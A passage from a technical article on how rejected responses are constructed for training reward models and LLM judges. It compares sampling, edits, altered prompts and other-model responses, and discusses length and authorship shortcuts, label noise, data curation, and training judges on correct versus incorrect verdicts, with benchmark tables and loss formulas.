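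Language models produced another 22% of the trajectories by making smaller edits to the highest-scoring ones. They changed only the text that the agent shows the user, not the recorded tool calls and results. Each edit was supposed to introduce one fault and keep the original style. For example, in an edited trajectory, a travel agent might look up the right trains but recommend one that misses a deadline the user has since moved forward. The builders discarded edits that changed the user's request, unintentionally contradicted the tool results, or made it easy to pick the better answer in the pair by length or formatting.

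The controls on length kept the average lengths of chosen and rejected examples within about 5% of each other in six of the benchmark's seven groups. In the seventh group, on refusing unsafe requests, rejected examples average 2,233 tokens and chosen ones 1,219, so a judge could do well there just by picking the shorter trajectory.

Qwen-Plus, the best judge tested, averaged only 70.0% accuracy on Plan-RewardBench. In a separate test of tool use, five judges picked the best of four attempts. Random picks scored 49.3, and perfect picks would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, closing about 48% of the gap between random and perfect picks, while a small Llama model that had scored near chance on the benchmark reached only 49.4. This suggests that the constructed pairs measure a useful ability, although most of the trajectories were unedited attempts. The test doesn't show how well such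 pairs work as training data.

### Taking answers from a different policy

A weaker model can also supply rejected answers without anyone ranking them. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer et al., 2026) used this method for tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. The chosen calls came from existing conversations in which an agent had completed its task. Six small language models then received the same conversations and tools, and each wrote its own next step. Any step that differed from the original call became a rejected response.

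The models produced 9.65 million candidate pairs, of which the researchers kept 46.8%. They most often removed a pair because the small model's call matched the original. In some parts of the data, up to 75% of the smallest model's rejected responses contained no call. Larger models more often called the right tool with the wrong details, and this mistake made up as much as half of their rejected responses. A developer can therefore get harder rejected responses by using a somewhat better model.

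A new call can differ from the original without being wrong. One rejected request for the price of Bitcoin differs from the chosen one only in giving the currency as "USD" instead of "usd", which matters only if the service is case-sensitive. The chosen call can also be wrong, as in one conversation where the weather service didn't recognise "Lisbon" and the agent had to try again with "Lisboa". Pötzsch and colleagues used the pairs to train a policy with direct preference optimisation, so their results don't show how much the pairs would improve a reward model.

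Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, gave up the requirement that the rejected response be worse. Their reward model, POLAR, receives a prompt and two responses, a reference and a candidate. In a first stage called pretraining, it learns to give a high score when both responses come from the same model. The researchers take the beginning of a text as the prompt and pick two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first model writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and the second writes one, b. The loss is

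loss = −log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, a₁, a₂) is the score of candidate a₂ when a₁ is the reference. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a reference added. Response b is rejected only because a different model wrote it. If the random draw had put the two models in the opposite order, a continuation by the first model would have been rejected. In the example with the pens, a correct answer of $24 could be either the chosen or the rejected response.

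People judge responses only in the second stage, when they rank three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, the second best is the chosen candidate, and the worst is the rejected candidate. When POLAR later trains a policy, it scores each response against a reference written by a strong language model.

Dou and colleagues trained versions of the reward model without pretraining and without references to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for reward models with 7 billion parameters. For the last column, the researchers used each reward model to train the same policy and tested the policy on 20 benchmarks.

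| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Average policy score |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 70.8% | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and references | 76.5% | 60.8 |
| Pretraining, human rankings and references | 76.3% | 63.2 |

The references account for all the gain in accuracy. Pretraining had almost no effect on accuracy but raised the policy's score by 2.4 points, so accuracy was again a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. At 1.8 billion parameters, pretraining raised accuracy by 1.4 points and the policy's score by 3.2 points. Rejected responses that are merely different can therefore help a reward model, but these results come from models also trained on human rankings.

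Pretraining alone did not produce a good reward model. Without the human rankings, the smaller POLAR model ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.5% for a general text-similarity tool used to pick the response closer to the reference.

Even the finished model puts a lot of weight on similarity to the reference answer. In one example, the question is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer as three. A close paraphrase scores −1.3, while a correct response that first spells out the word scores −6.5, a heavy penalty for a difference in form. Both still rank above responses with the wrong final answer, which score −9.5 or lower.

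### Cost, certainty and resemblance to real mistakes

| Method | Cost | Certainty that the rejected answer is worse | Resemblance to real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and ranking or checking | Low with an automatic checker, high with human annotators or several judges | High with a reliable checker, lower with a ranking | High, especially if the samples come from the policy that the reward model will score |
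| Altered prompt | Low: a few extra calls to a language model | Fairly high if someone checks that the two prompts differ | Limited to responses that miss the question |
| Editing | Very low for rules, high for skilled people | High if the original was right at the point of the edit | Depends on the editor's choice of faults |
| Different policy | Low per response, but POLAR used 3.6 trillion tokens of them | Low without a further check | Real mistakes, but another model's |

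None of these experiments compared all four methods on the same prompts with the same budget, so the table can't show which one trains the best reward model. When an automatic checker exists and the policy still makes mistakes, sampling is the natural first choice because it provides realistic errors and fairly reliable labels with little effort. Edits can supply faults too rare to appear in the samples, such as an agent ignoring a changed deadline. Altered prompts are more useful for open-ended requests, where no checker exists but one can still tell whether a response answers the question.

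Unranked responses from other models are the hardest to justify for a small project. Pretraining the larger POLAR model on them took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, while the second stage of training took about 8 GPU-hours. That second stage still needed human rankings, because a response's source doesn't show whether the response is good.

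## How poor rejected answers mislead a reward model

Rejected answers can mislead a reward model in two ways. They can differ from the chosen answers in something other than quality, such as length or authorship, and the model may learn that difference instead. They can also be mislabeled, because they are as good as the chosen answers or better.

### Shortcuts from authorship and length

As the density-ratio result predicts, any property more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones can raise the score, even a shortcut such as length or authorship.

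Li and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of captions for the same image, with a person's caption as the chosen response and a language model's as the rejected one. On Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers about images, the reward model picked the better answer only 36% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. They conclude that it had learned to recognise human authors. Both answers in each benchmark pair come from models, so authorship can't help there, and the features that made an answer look human tended to appear in the worse one.

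The scorer also increased errors in best-of-N sampling. Li and colleagues had it pick one of 16 captions in four tests and measured how often the pick mentioned an object that was not in the image. The rate was higher for the scorer's picks than for random ones in all four tests, at 41% to 43% compared with 37% to 41%.

The problem disappeared when the same model wrote both captions. The chosen response was the model's own caption, the rejected one was a copy with errors inserted, and the scorer reached 68.9% on the benchmark. Askell and colleagues took the same precaution by using model-written code on both sides of their comparison.

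Using captions of other images as the rejected responses caused a milder failure. The model reached 99% accuracy in training but scored 55.9% on the benchmark, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model's likelihoods. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but the same kind of model reached 58.2% when the rejected responses were edited copies of the chosen captions. The difference was largest in a category on safety and bias, where results depend heavily on length. The model trained on other images' captions scored 22.4% there, compared with 45.1% for the one trained on edited copies.

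To detect a shortcut, developers need test pairs from another source, preferably ones in which the surface feature points to the wrong answer.

### Polished answers that are wrong

Such tests exposed serious weaknesses in the judges of 2024. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of six existing judges. They proposed an explanation for each group of mistakes, tried it on further examples, and kept it if most of the judges lost accuracy. Six tendencies remained:

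- **Length:** preferring the longer answer.
- **Concreteness:** trusting an answer more because it cites authorities, numbers or technical terms.
- **Empty reference:** when a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, preferring an invented summary to a request for the text.
- **Content continuation:** preferring an answer that continues the user's text to one that follows the instruction about it.
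- **Nested instruction:** preferring an answer to a question inside the user's text, when the user asked for something else, such as a translation.
- **Familiar knowledge:** preferring a well-known fact or saying to an answer that fits the request.

These tendencies can push a judge's accuracy far below chance. On LLMBar, GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 80.5% of ordinary pairs, but in only 20.1% of one set of pairs where the worse answer looks good and departs from the instruction.

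Park and colleagues assumed that judges pick up these preferences from their training data, so they added pairs that contradict those preferences. The rejected answer in each pair has a serious error but is otherwise more appealing than the chosen one. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that exploit a particular tendency, but the results were not difficult enough. Two other methods worked better. In one, a stronger model answers a slightly different instruction, much as in NVIDIA's later method. In the other, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a specified fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both ranked correctly, along with pairs whose rejected answer was unintentionally correct. This removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

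They added these to about 268,000 existing training examples, an increase of 3%. The resulting judge improved in every category of the three benchmarks they used. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, part of the gain on LLMBar is probably due to its pairs being constructed in a similar way to the new training pairs. Keeping the share of new pairs small may also have helped, because a judge trained only on polished wrong answers could learn to penalise polish, just as the linear scorer trained only on long wrong answers learned to penalise length.

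### Edits and length limits

Changing one fact in the chosen answer gives a rejected answer with the same author, almost the same style and usually the same length. Li and colleagues trained one linear scorer on 15,000 captions paired with edited copies and another on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a published preference dataset. The scorer trained on edited captions reached 57.4% accuracy on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 54.4% for the one trained on RLAIF-V. On a second benchmark, the figures were 70.9% and 66.0%. The captions were more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the first scorer was trained on more text. Training the whole network on the RLAIF-V pairs raised their result on the five categories to 61.3%, so the advantage of edits may be limited to small scorers.

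Edits could create their own shortcut if the scorer learns to detect edited text instead of errors. Li and colleagues tested for this with edits that kept the caption true. Their smaller scorer rated the original higher in 51.2% of cases, close to no preference, and the larger one did so in only 29.1%. Neither simply favoured unedited text, but the larger scorer's preference for the edited version shows that something other than truth affected its scores.

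The edits also did not remove the effect of length, even though about two thirds of the pairs in Li and colleagues' main dataset had exactly equal lengths. On the safety and bias category, one scorer trained this way got 99.8% right and a larger one got 18.7%, because the smaller tended to favour short answers and the larger favoured long ones. The training method also compares each chosen caption with the rejected versions of other captions, which do differ in length, and the loss does not force the weight on length to zero.

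A simpler precaution is to pair only answers of similar length. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, built a benchmark of answers to questions about videos and kept a pair only if

|l₁ − l₂| / min(l₁, l₂) < 0.25

where l₁ and l₂ are the two word counts. A 400-word answer could therefore appear with one of up to 499 words. In the final 2,100 pairs, chosen answers average 1,143 words and rejected ones 1,159. Wei and colleagues also removed pairs with large differences in length from their training data, but they combined this with other filters, so their results don't show how much it helped. Their limit is strict compared with what Park and colleagues found, which was that length began to sway a trained judge when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

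Length can affect the ideal score even when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length across a dataset. Li and colleagues give an example in which half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones are short. The table applies their numbers to a dataset of summaries and proofs.

| Type of response | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 40% | 10% |
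| Long summary | 10% | 40% |
| Short proof | 10% | 40% |
| Long proof | 40% | 10% |

A short summary is four times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and a long summary is a quarter as common. The ideal margin in favour of the short summary is therefore log 4 − log(1/4), or about 2.8. The long proof has the same margin over the short one. These margins could reflect what users want or be an accident of how the developer collected the responses. Balancing length separately for each type of request would remove them.

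### Adding pairs that cancel a shortcut

Length is easy to measure, but a developer may not know which other shortcuts the data contain. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that does not require developers to list these shortcuts. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and clarity, and Crome then adds two kinds of pair to an existing dataset.

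In the first kind, the two answers differ mainly in one of the listed qualities. The language model creates a new rejected answer by making a good answer worse in that quality, or a new chosen answer by making a poor one better. For example, it might change a correct explanation of why the sky is blue to say that the sky reflects the ocean.

The second kind has no rejected answer. The method takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, such as how to reset a router, and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so a difference in their length or formatting should not affect the scores. For these pairs the loss is

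loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Ties of this kind also help with a side effect of rewriting. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the first kind of pair rewards length too, but the same two answers appear again as a tie under an unrelated question.

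Srivastava and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on UltraFeedback with and without the new pairs. They also tested RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Underlying model | Original data | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
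| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

The largest model gained most on safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM was better on Chat Hard for the two larger models, by 3.3 points and 1.0 point. The researchers also tested on reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of benchmark examples without changing their meaning. For this test, they trained judges that receive both answers at once and used an open model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the new pairs. Accuracy was 60.0% with the original data, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome. The Crome judge scored 85.2% on unaltered RewardBench pairs, so changes that should not matter still lowered its accuracy by about 17 points.

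The ties contributed to these results. Srivastava and colleagues tried several ways of making them, and every version beat a model trained only on the first kind of pair. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style.

Crome also helped with best-of-N sampling. GPT-4 compared the answers a Crome model picked with those an ordinary reward model picked. With four candidates, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, and with 32 candidates it won 45% and lost 22%. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so the gap the researchers emphasise grows with the number of candidates because ties become rarer.

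### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Another approach leaves the pairs as they are and reduces the influence of those that encourage a shortcut. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rules to make variants of each chosen answer with simpler formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone, but the same content. During training, the current reward model scores these variants as well as the original pair. If removing the formatting changes the margin a great deal, the model is probably relying on formatting. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

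weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if some variants score below the rejected answer. Suppose the margin is 1.5 for the original answer and 1.0 for its only variant. The change is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and tested on RM-Bench. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in RM-Bench's easy pairs, matches it in style in the normal pairs, and has a less elaborate style in the hard pairs.

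| Model and training method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary loss | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, weights fixed before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary loss | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

The 8.7-point gain on hard pairs is large, but it only raises the smaller model from below chance to chance. The model's accuracy still differs by 41 points between easy and hard pairs, so style still strongly influences its scores. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

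Setting the weights on the pairs once, before training, made the model worse than using no weights. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned any shortcuts from the data, so its sensitivity to formatting poorly predicts which pairs will cause trouble later. Results improved steadily as the researchers updated the weights more often.

DynaCF examines only the chosen answer, so it can miss a shortcut in the rejected one, such as an opening phrase that is common in rejected answers but absent from chosen ones. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Lower weights also can't separate length from correctness if the two always go together in the data.

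### Rejected answers that are not worse

The second fault is in the labels. Annotators make mistakes, disagree, or have to choose between answers too close in quality to rank. The amount of harm depends on whether the errors are random.

Suppose careful annotators would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and that 20% of labels then flip at random. The share of labels that favour A is

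0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The first term covers correct preferences that stay unchanged, and the second covers opposite preferences that flip. The ideal Bradley–Terry margin is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin.

The same holds for any pair. If p is the true preference, e the share of labels that flip, and q the preference in the data, then

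q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random errors therefore pull every preference towards 50% by the same factor, which is 0.6 when e is 20%. They can't reverse an ordering unless more than half of the labels flip, but they do slow learning. When two responses are close in quality, it takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many comparisons to tell which is better.

Errors that depend on a feature of the answers are more dangerous. Suppose annotators rarely check long answers carefully, so 60% of labels flip when the wrong answer is long and 10% otherwise. If the wrong answer is long in a fifth of the pairs, the overall error rate is still 20%. The true preference for the correct answer is again 90%.

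| Pairs | Share of data | Labels that flip | Labels favouring the correct answer | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer is long | 20% | 60% | 42% | −0.32 |
| All other pairs | 80% | 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| All pairs, if errors were random | 100% | 20% | 74% | 1.05 |

In the first row the margin is negative, so the reward model learns to score long wrong answers higher. Collecting more labels in the same way would only reinforce this error.

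### Finding and treating doubtful pairs

Real datasets contain many doubtful labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

To find the doubtful pairs, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative in about a quarter of the pairs, so the models tended to rank the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label. Other averages were close to zero, such as 0.003 for a pair in which a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind the user wants. By contrast, refusing to give a singer's home address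 scored 9.16 higher on average than providing one.

The researchers then had GPT-4 label a validation set. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, about 54% of pairs with margins near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but a pattern this strong suggests that the average margin identifies many wrong labels.

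Next, they divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining tenths produced useful models, but the model trained on the highest tenth was not the best. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero, which the researchers attribute to superficial patterns in the most obvious pairs.

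They tried several treatments. One was to swap the chosen and rejected responses in pairs with negative averages. This turned the two lowest tenths into useful training data. Another was label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m)

Here m is the margin and α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. With α = 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The model is therefore less likely to fit a doubtful label with an extreme score. Smoothing also improved the model trained on the most obvious tenth of pairs. A third treatment required a larger score gap in pairs with a higher average margin, as Meta did for Llama 2.

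The treatments' apparent benefit depended on the test set. On the original validation labels, the untreated model did better than the models trained on swapped or smoothed labels. On GPT-4's labels, its accuracy fluctuated and the treated models were more stable. A validation set with the same labelling errors as the training data can therefore favour a model that has learned them. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the reward models to train policies, the treated models also made training steadier and improved responses to harmful requests more than responses to ordinary requests for help.

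Voting works best when label errors are close to random, since models that learn the general pattern will disagree with isolated mistakes. If annotators consistently prefer long wrong answers, all ten models can learn that preference and vote to keep the bad labels. They might also flag correct labels as mistakes.

A later audit suggests that doubtful labels remain common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a separate reward model to score the pairs in five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The remaining pairs aren't necessarily mislabelled, because the reward model also makes errors. If it were right on 85% of pairs, independently of the labelling errors, 75% agreement would imply that about 14% of labels were wrong.

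The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because faults such as missing features are easier to see. But in some of its pairs, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more commentary. These pairs have both problems, since the rejected program is no worse and the only difference is one the reward model could use as a shortcut.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller dataset from the five. A Llama policy trained on the best original dataset had an average benchmark score of 53.96. Keeping only pairs with good prompts and a higher-scoring chosen response raised the score to 54.16, and adding back selected pairs on mathematics, code and instruction following raised it to 56.04. The final dataset was 30% smaller than the best original. They trained policies with direct preference optimisation, so the gains may differ for reward models.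 Still, the result suggests that filtering by agreement alone can remove whole types of useful pair.

### Curating labels on a large scale

The strongest evidence that better labels improve reward models comes from the makers of Skywork-Reward-V2, the top model in the RewardBench 2 results described earlier. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They began with a cycle that combined human and automatic labelling:

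1. Language models describe each pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice is and what a good answer requires.
2. Annotators check a small set of pairs. They can use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
3. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models and takes a test on the pairs that people checked.
4. For each test pair, the system retrieves similar unchecked pairs. It takes eight if the reward model ranked the test pair wrongly, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right order.
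5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. The second stage handled the rest automatically, keeping a pair if the original label agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-checked data and at least one other judge, either the best reward model from the first stage or a group of language models.

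Human checking helped mainly when annotators had good information. The table shows a reward model's average benchmark score after one round of labelling under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also the description of the pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and full instructions | 74.2 |

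Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. Language models alone agreed with the human-checked labels 75% of the time on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without tools agreed 81% and 76% of the time, and language models guided by similar human-checked examples agreed 93% and 84% of the time. A sizeable share of the labels on subjective questions therefore remained open to dispute.

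The final model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained a version that included discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, which averaged 88.6. Swapping is useful because a confidently wrong label still shows that the two answers differ in quality.

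Better labels also went with less reliance on style. These are the results on RM-Bench, including a reward model trained with Park and colleagues' data:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open model, 70 billion parameters | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| OffsetBias, 8 billion | 83.9% | 73.2% | 56.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 with swapped pairs, 8 billion | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

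The OffsetBias model slightly outperformed a much larger one on hard pairs, despite doing worse on the others. Skywork-Reward-V2 did far better on all three. The models differ in the amount of training data as well as its quality, so this table alone can't show how much of the improvement came from curation.

### Whether more data helps

In an experiment with an early version of the Skywork data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training set. The resulting reward model was no better than the initial one, which had trained on a seed set of about 80,000 pairs. With curated data, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early Skywork data, already beat the best earlier open model.

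Random labelling errors can't easily explain why 12 million pairs made no difference. For responses of similar quality, pairs with a fifth of their labels flipped at random would still carry about a third as much information as clean pairs. The initial model also had room to improve, since training on the curated pairs did improve it. The uncurated pairs probably contained systematic errors or shortcuts that offset what the model learned from the correct labels.

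None of these experiments put equal amounts of the two faults into the same dataset, so they don't directly measure which is worse. The arithmetic and the below-chance results suggest that a consistent shortcut does more harm than the same share of random labelling errors. More data can average out random errors, but it reinforces a shortcut if the new pairs share it. Labelling errors that depend on length or style behave like shortcuts, so more data doesn't fix them either.

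Wrong labels may also encourage shortcuts indirectly. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on features such as text format. They did not study this in detail. A plausible explanation is that when labels contradict each other about content, content predicts them less well, so surface features that still correlate with the chosen answer become relatively more useful.

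## Judges that write their verdicts, and learning from wrong verdicts

A generative judge's verdict usually consists of written reasons and a final choice. Training can therefore involve both the bad responses the judge evaluates and the bad verdicts it writes about them.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, give a question that can illustrate the difference. A rectangular prism has a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres, and the user asks for its height. Answer 1 divides 96 by 16 and gets 6. Answer 2 does the same division and gets 5, so it is the rejected response. A judge that compares them might write any of these verdicts:

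| Verdict | Final choice | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 96 / 16 is 6, so Answer 2 has an arithmetic error. Answer 1 is better. | Right | Sound |
| Both use the right formula, but Answer 2 is shorter. Answer 2 is better. | Wrong | Miss the error |
| Both are correct, but Answer 1 explains its steps. Answer 1 is better. | Right | False |

Answer 2 is a bad response regardless of what the judge writes about it. The verdict in favour of Answer 2 is also bad, and a developer can train the judge to avoid writing it. A scalar reward model cannot be trained this way because it outputs only a number.

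### From labelled pairs to training verdicts

Developers can get good and bad verdicts from ordinary preference data without anyone writing or grading verdicts by hand. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, they sample several verdicts on a labelled pair without showing the judge the label, then sort the verdicts by whether the final choice matches the label. The simplest way to train on the sorted verdicts is imitation, which raises the probability of the correct ones and discards the others.

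Another option is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the judge in the place of the policy. Each training example consists of a correct verdict j⁺ and an incorrect verdict j⁻ on the same two responses:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(j⁺ | p) / π₀(j⁺ | p)] − β log [π(j⁻ | p) / π₀(j⁻ | p)])

Here p is the judging prompt, including both responses, π is the judge, π₀ is a frozen copy of the judge from before this training, and β is a constant, often 0.1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but the score of a verdict is now β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. The loss starts at 0.69. If the correct verdict becomes ten times as probable and the incorrect one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49.

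The third option is reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm takes each verdict's reward, subtracts the average reward for all verdicts on the same pair, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If six of eight verdicts are right, each right one gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so training makes the wrong verdicts less likely. If all eight are right, each gets 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

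DPO has the same difficulty, since it needs at least one correct and one incorrect verdict. Ye and colleagues solve this by giving the model a hint about which answer is better and asking it to explain why, once with the true label and once with the labels reversed. This produces both kinds of verdict for almost any pair.

They also explain why imitation might not be enough. The verdict "Answer 1 has logical errors, so Answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for others. A judge trained to imitate both may learn the wording without learning when each verdict applies. DPO compares two verdicts on the same pair, so the wording they share largely cancels out.

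### What wrong verdicts add to imitation

Ye and colleagues tested this with Con-J, a judge with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on private datasets of about 120,000 pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. The table shows the accuracy of Con-J and of a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs.

| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
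| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Imitation of correct verdicts | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Correct against incorrect verdicts, without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Correct against incorrect verdicts, with hints | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

Imitating correct verdicts barely helped, while training the model to contrast correct and incorrect verdicts raised accuracy by 8 to 22 points over the untrained model. Both versions used the same starting model and preference data, so additional training alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the model had written the correct verdicts itself and may have had little to learn from copying them. Imitating a stronger judge could work better. The scalar model, which was trained without verdicts, was nearly as accurate on mathematics and code, so the wrong verdicts mostly helped the generative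 judge reach the scalar model's accuracy.

Writing reasons did seem to protect Con-J from shortcuts. Ye and colleagues rewrote some of the mathematics pairs so that the right answer used everyday language and the wrong answer used formal language, then reversed this pattern in the test. When more than 20% of the training pairs had the pattern, Con-J clearly outperformed a version that gave only its choice. It also outperformed the scalar model.

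Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a judge in two stages, first by imitation and then by contrast. GPT-4o wrote verdicts on labelled pairs, and a model with 32 billion parameters learned to imitate about 20,000 verdicts that picked the right response in both orders of presentation. This judge then wrote six verdicts on each pair that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently. These verdicts supplied about 20,000 examples for DPO, which included a small additional term for imitating the correct verdict.

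| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 87.0 |
| Imitation only, from the base model | 87.7 |
| DPO only, from the instruction-tuned model | 91.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 92.7 |

The five-point gain from the second stage can't be credited to learning from wrong verdicts alone, because that stage also added training and harder pairs. A control model trained only to imitate the correct verdicts on the hard pairs would separate these effects, but Yu and colleagues don't report one. They found that doubling the DPO data to 40,000 examples brought no clear improvement, so the amount of training doesn't explain the whole gain.

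A later test found much smaller gains on other benchmarks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, compared this judge with an instruction-tuned model of the same size and with their own judge:

| Judge, 32 billion parameters | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.6 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| Yu and colleagues' judge | 92.7 | 63.9 | 73.7 | 56.4 | 71.7 |
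| CompassJudger-2 | 92.6 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 73.3 |

Yu and colleagues' judge gained seven points on RewardBench but lost almost as many on JudgerBenchV2. Zhang, Cao and colleagues built JudgerBenchV2 themselves and took its reference verdicts from three language models, so it may favour their approach. Still, a RewardBench score overstates how much this training improves judging in general.

CompassJudger-2 imitates only correct verdicts, which a larger model writes, but it uses a wrong answer at one point. Where the verdict names the better response, an extra loss compares the probability of the right letter with that of the wrong one:

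loss = max(0, 10 − log π(right letter) + log π(wrong letter))

This loss reaches zero only when the right letter is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the average score on the four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, and about two thirds of the gain came from RMB. A DPO-style loss on the same letters gave 69.5, slightly worse than no extra loss. Contrasting verdicts that differ only in the final letter is therefore less reliable than Con-J's approach, in which the reasons differ too.

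### Right choices for wrong reasons

Sorting verdicts by their final choice has a serious weakness, because a judge that misses the real difference between two responses still has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Suppose a judge identifies the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning would all reinforce those guesses.

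Con-J wrote such a verdict on a problem about soldiers building a line 2,000 metres long. They average 350 metres a day for three days, and the question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. One answer is 700 metres and the other is 475, which is correct. Con-J chose the correct answer, but in its reasons it described both as accurate and never mentioned the error. As training made Con-J's choices more accurate, its reasons also became more accurate on average, but less consistent with its choices.

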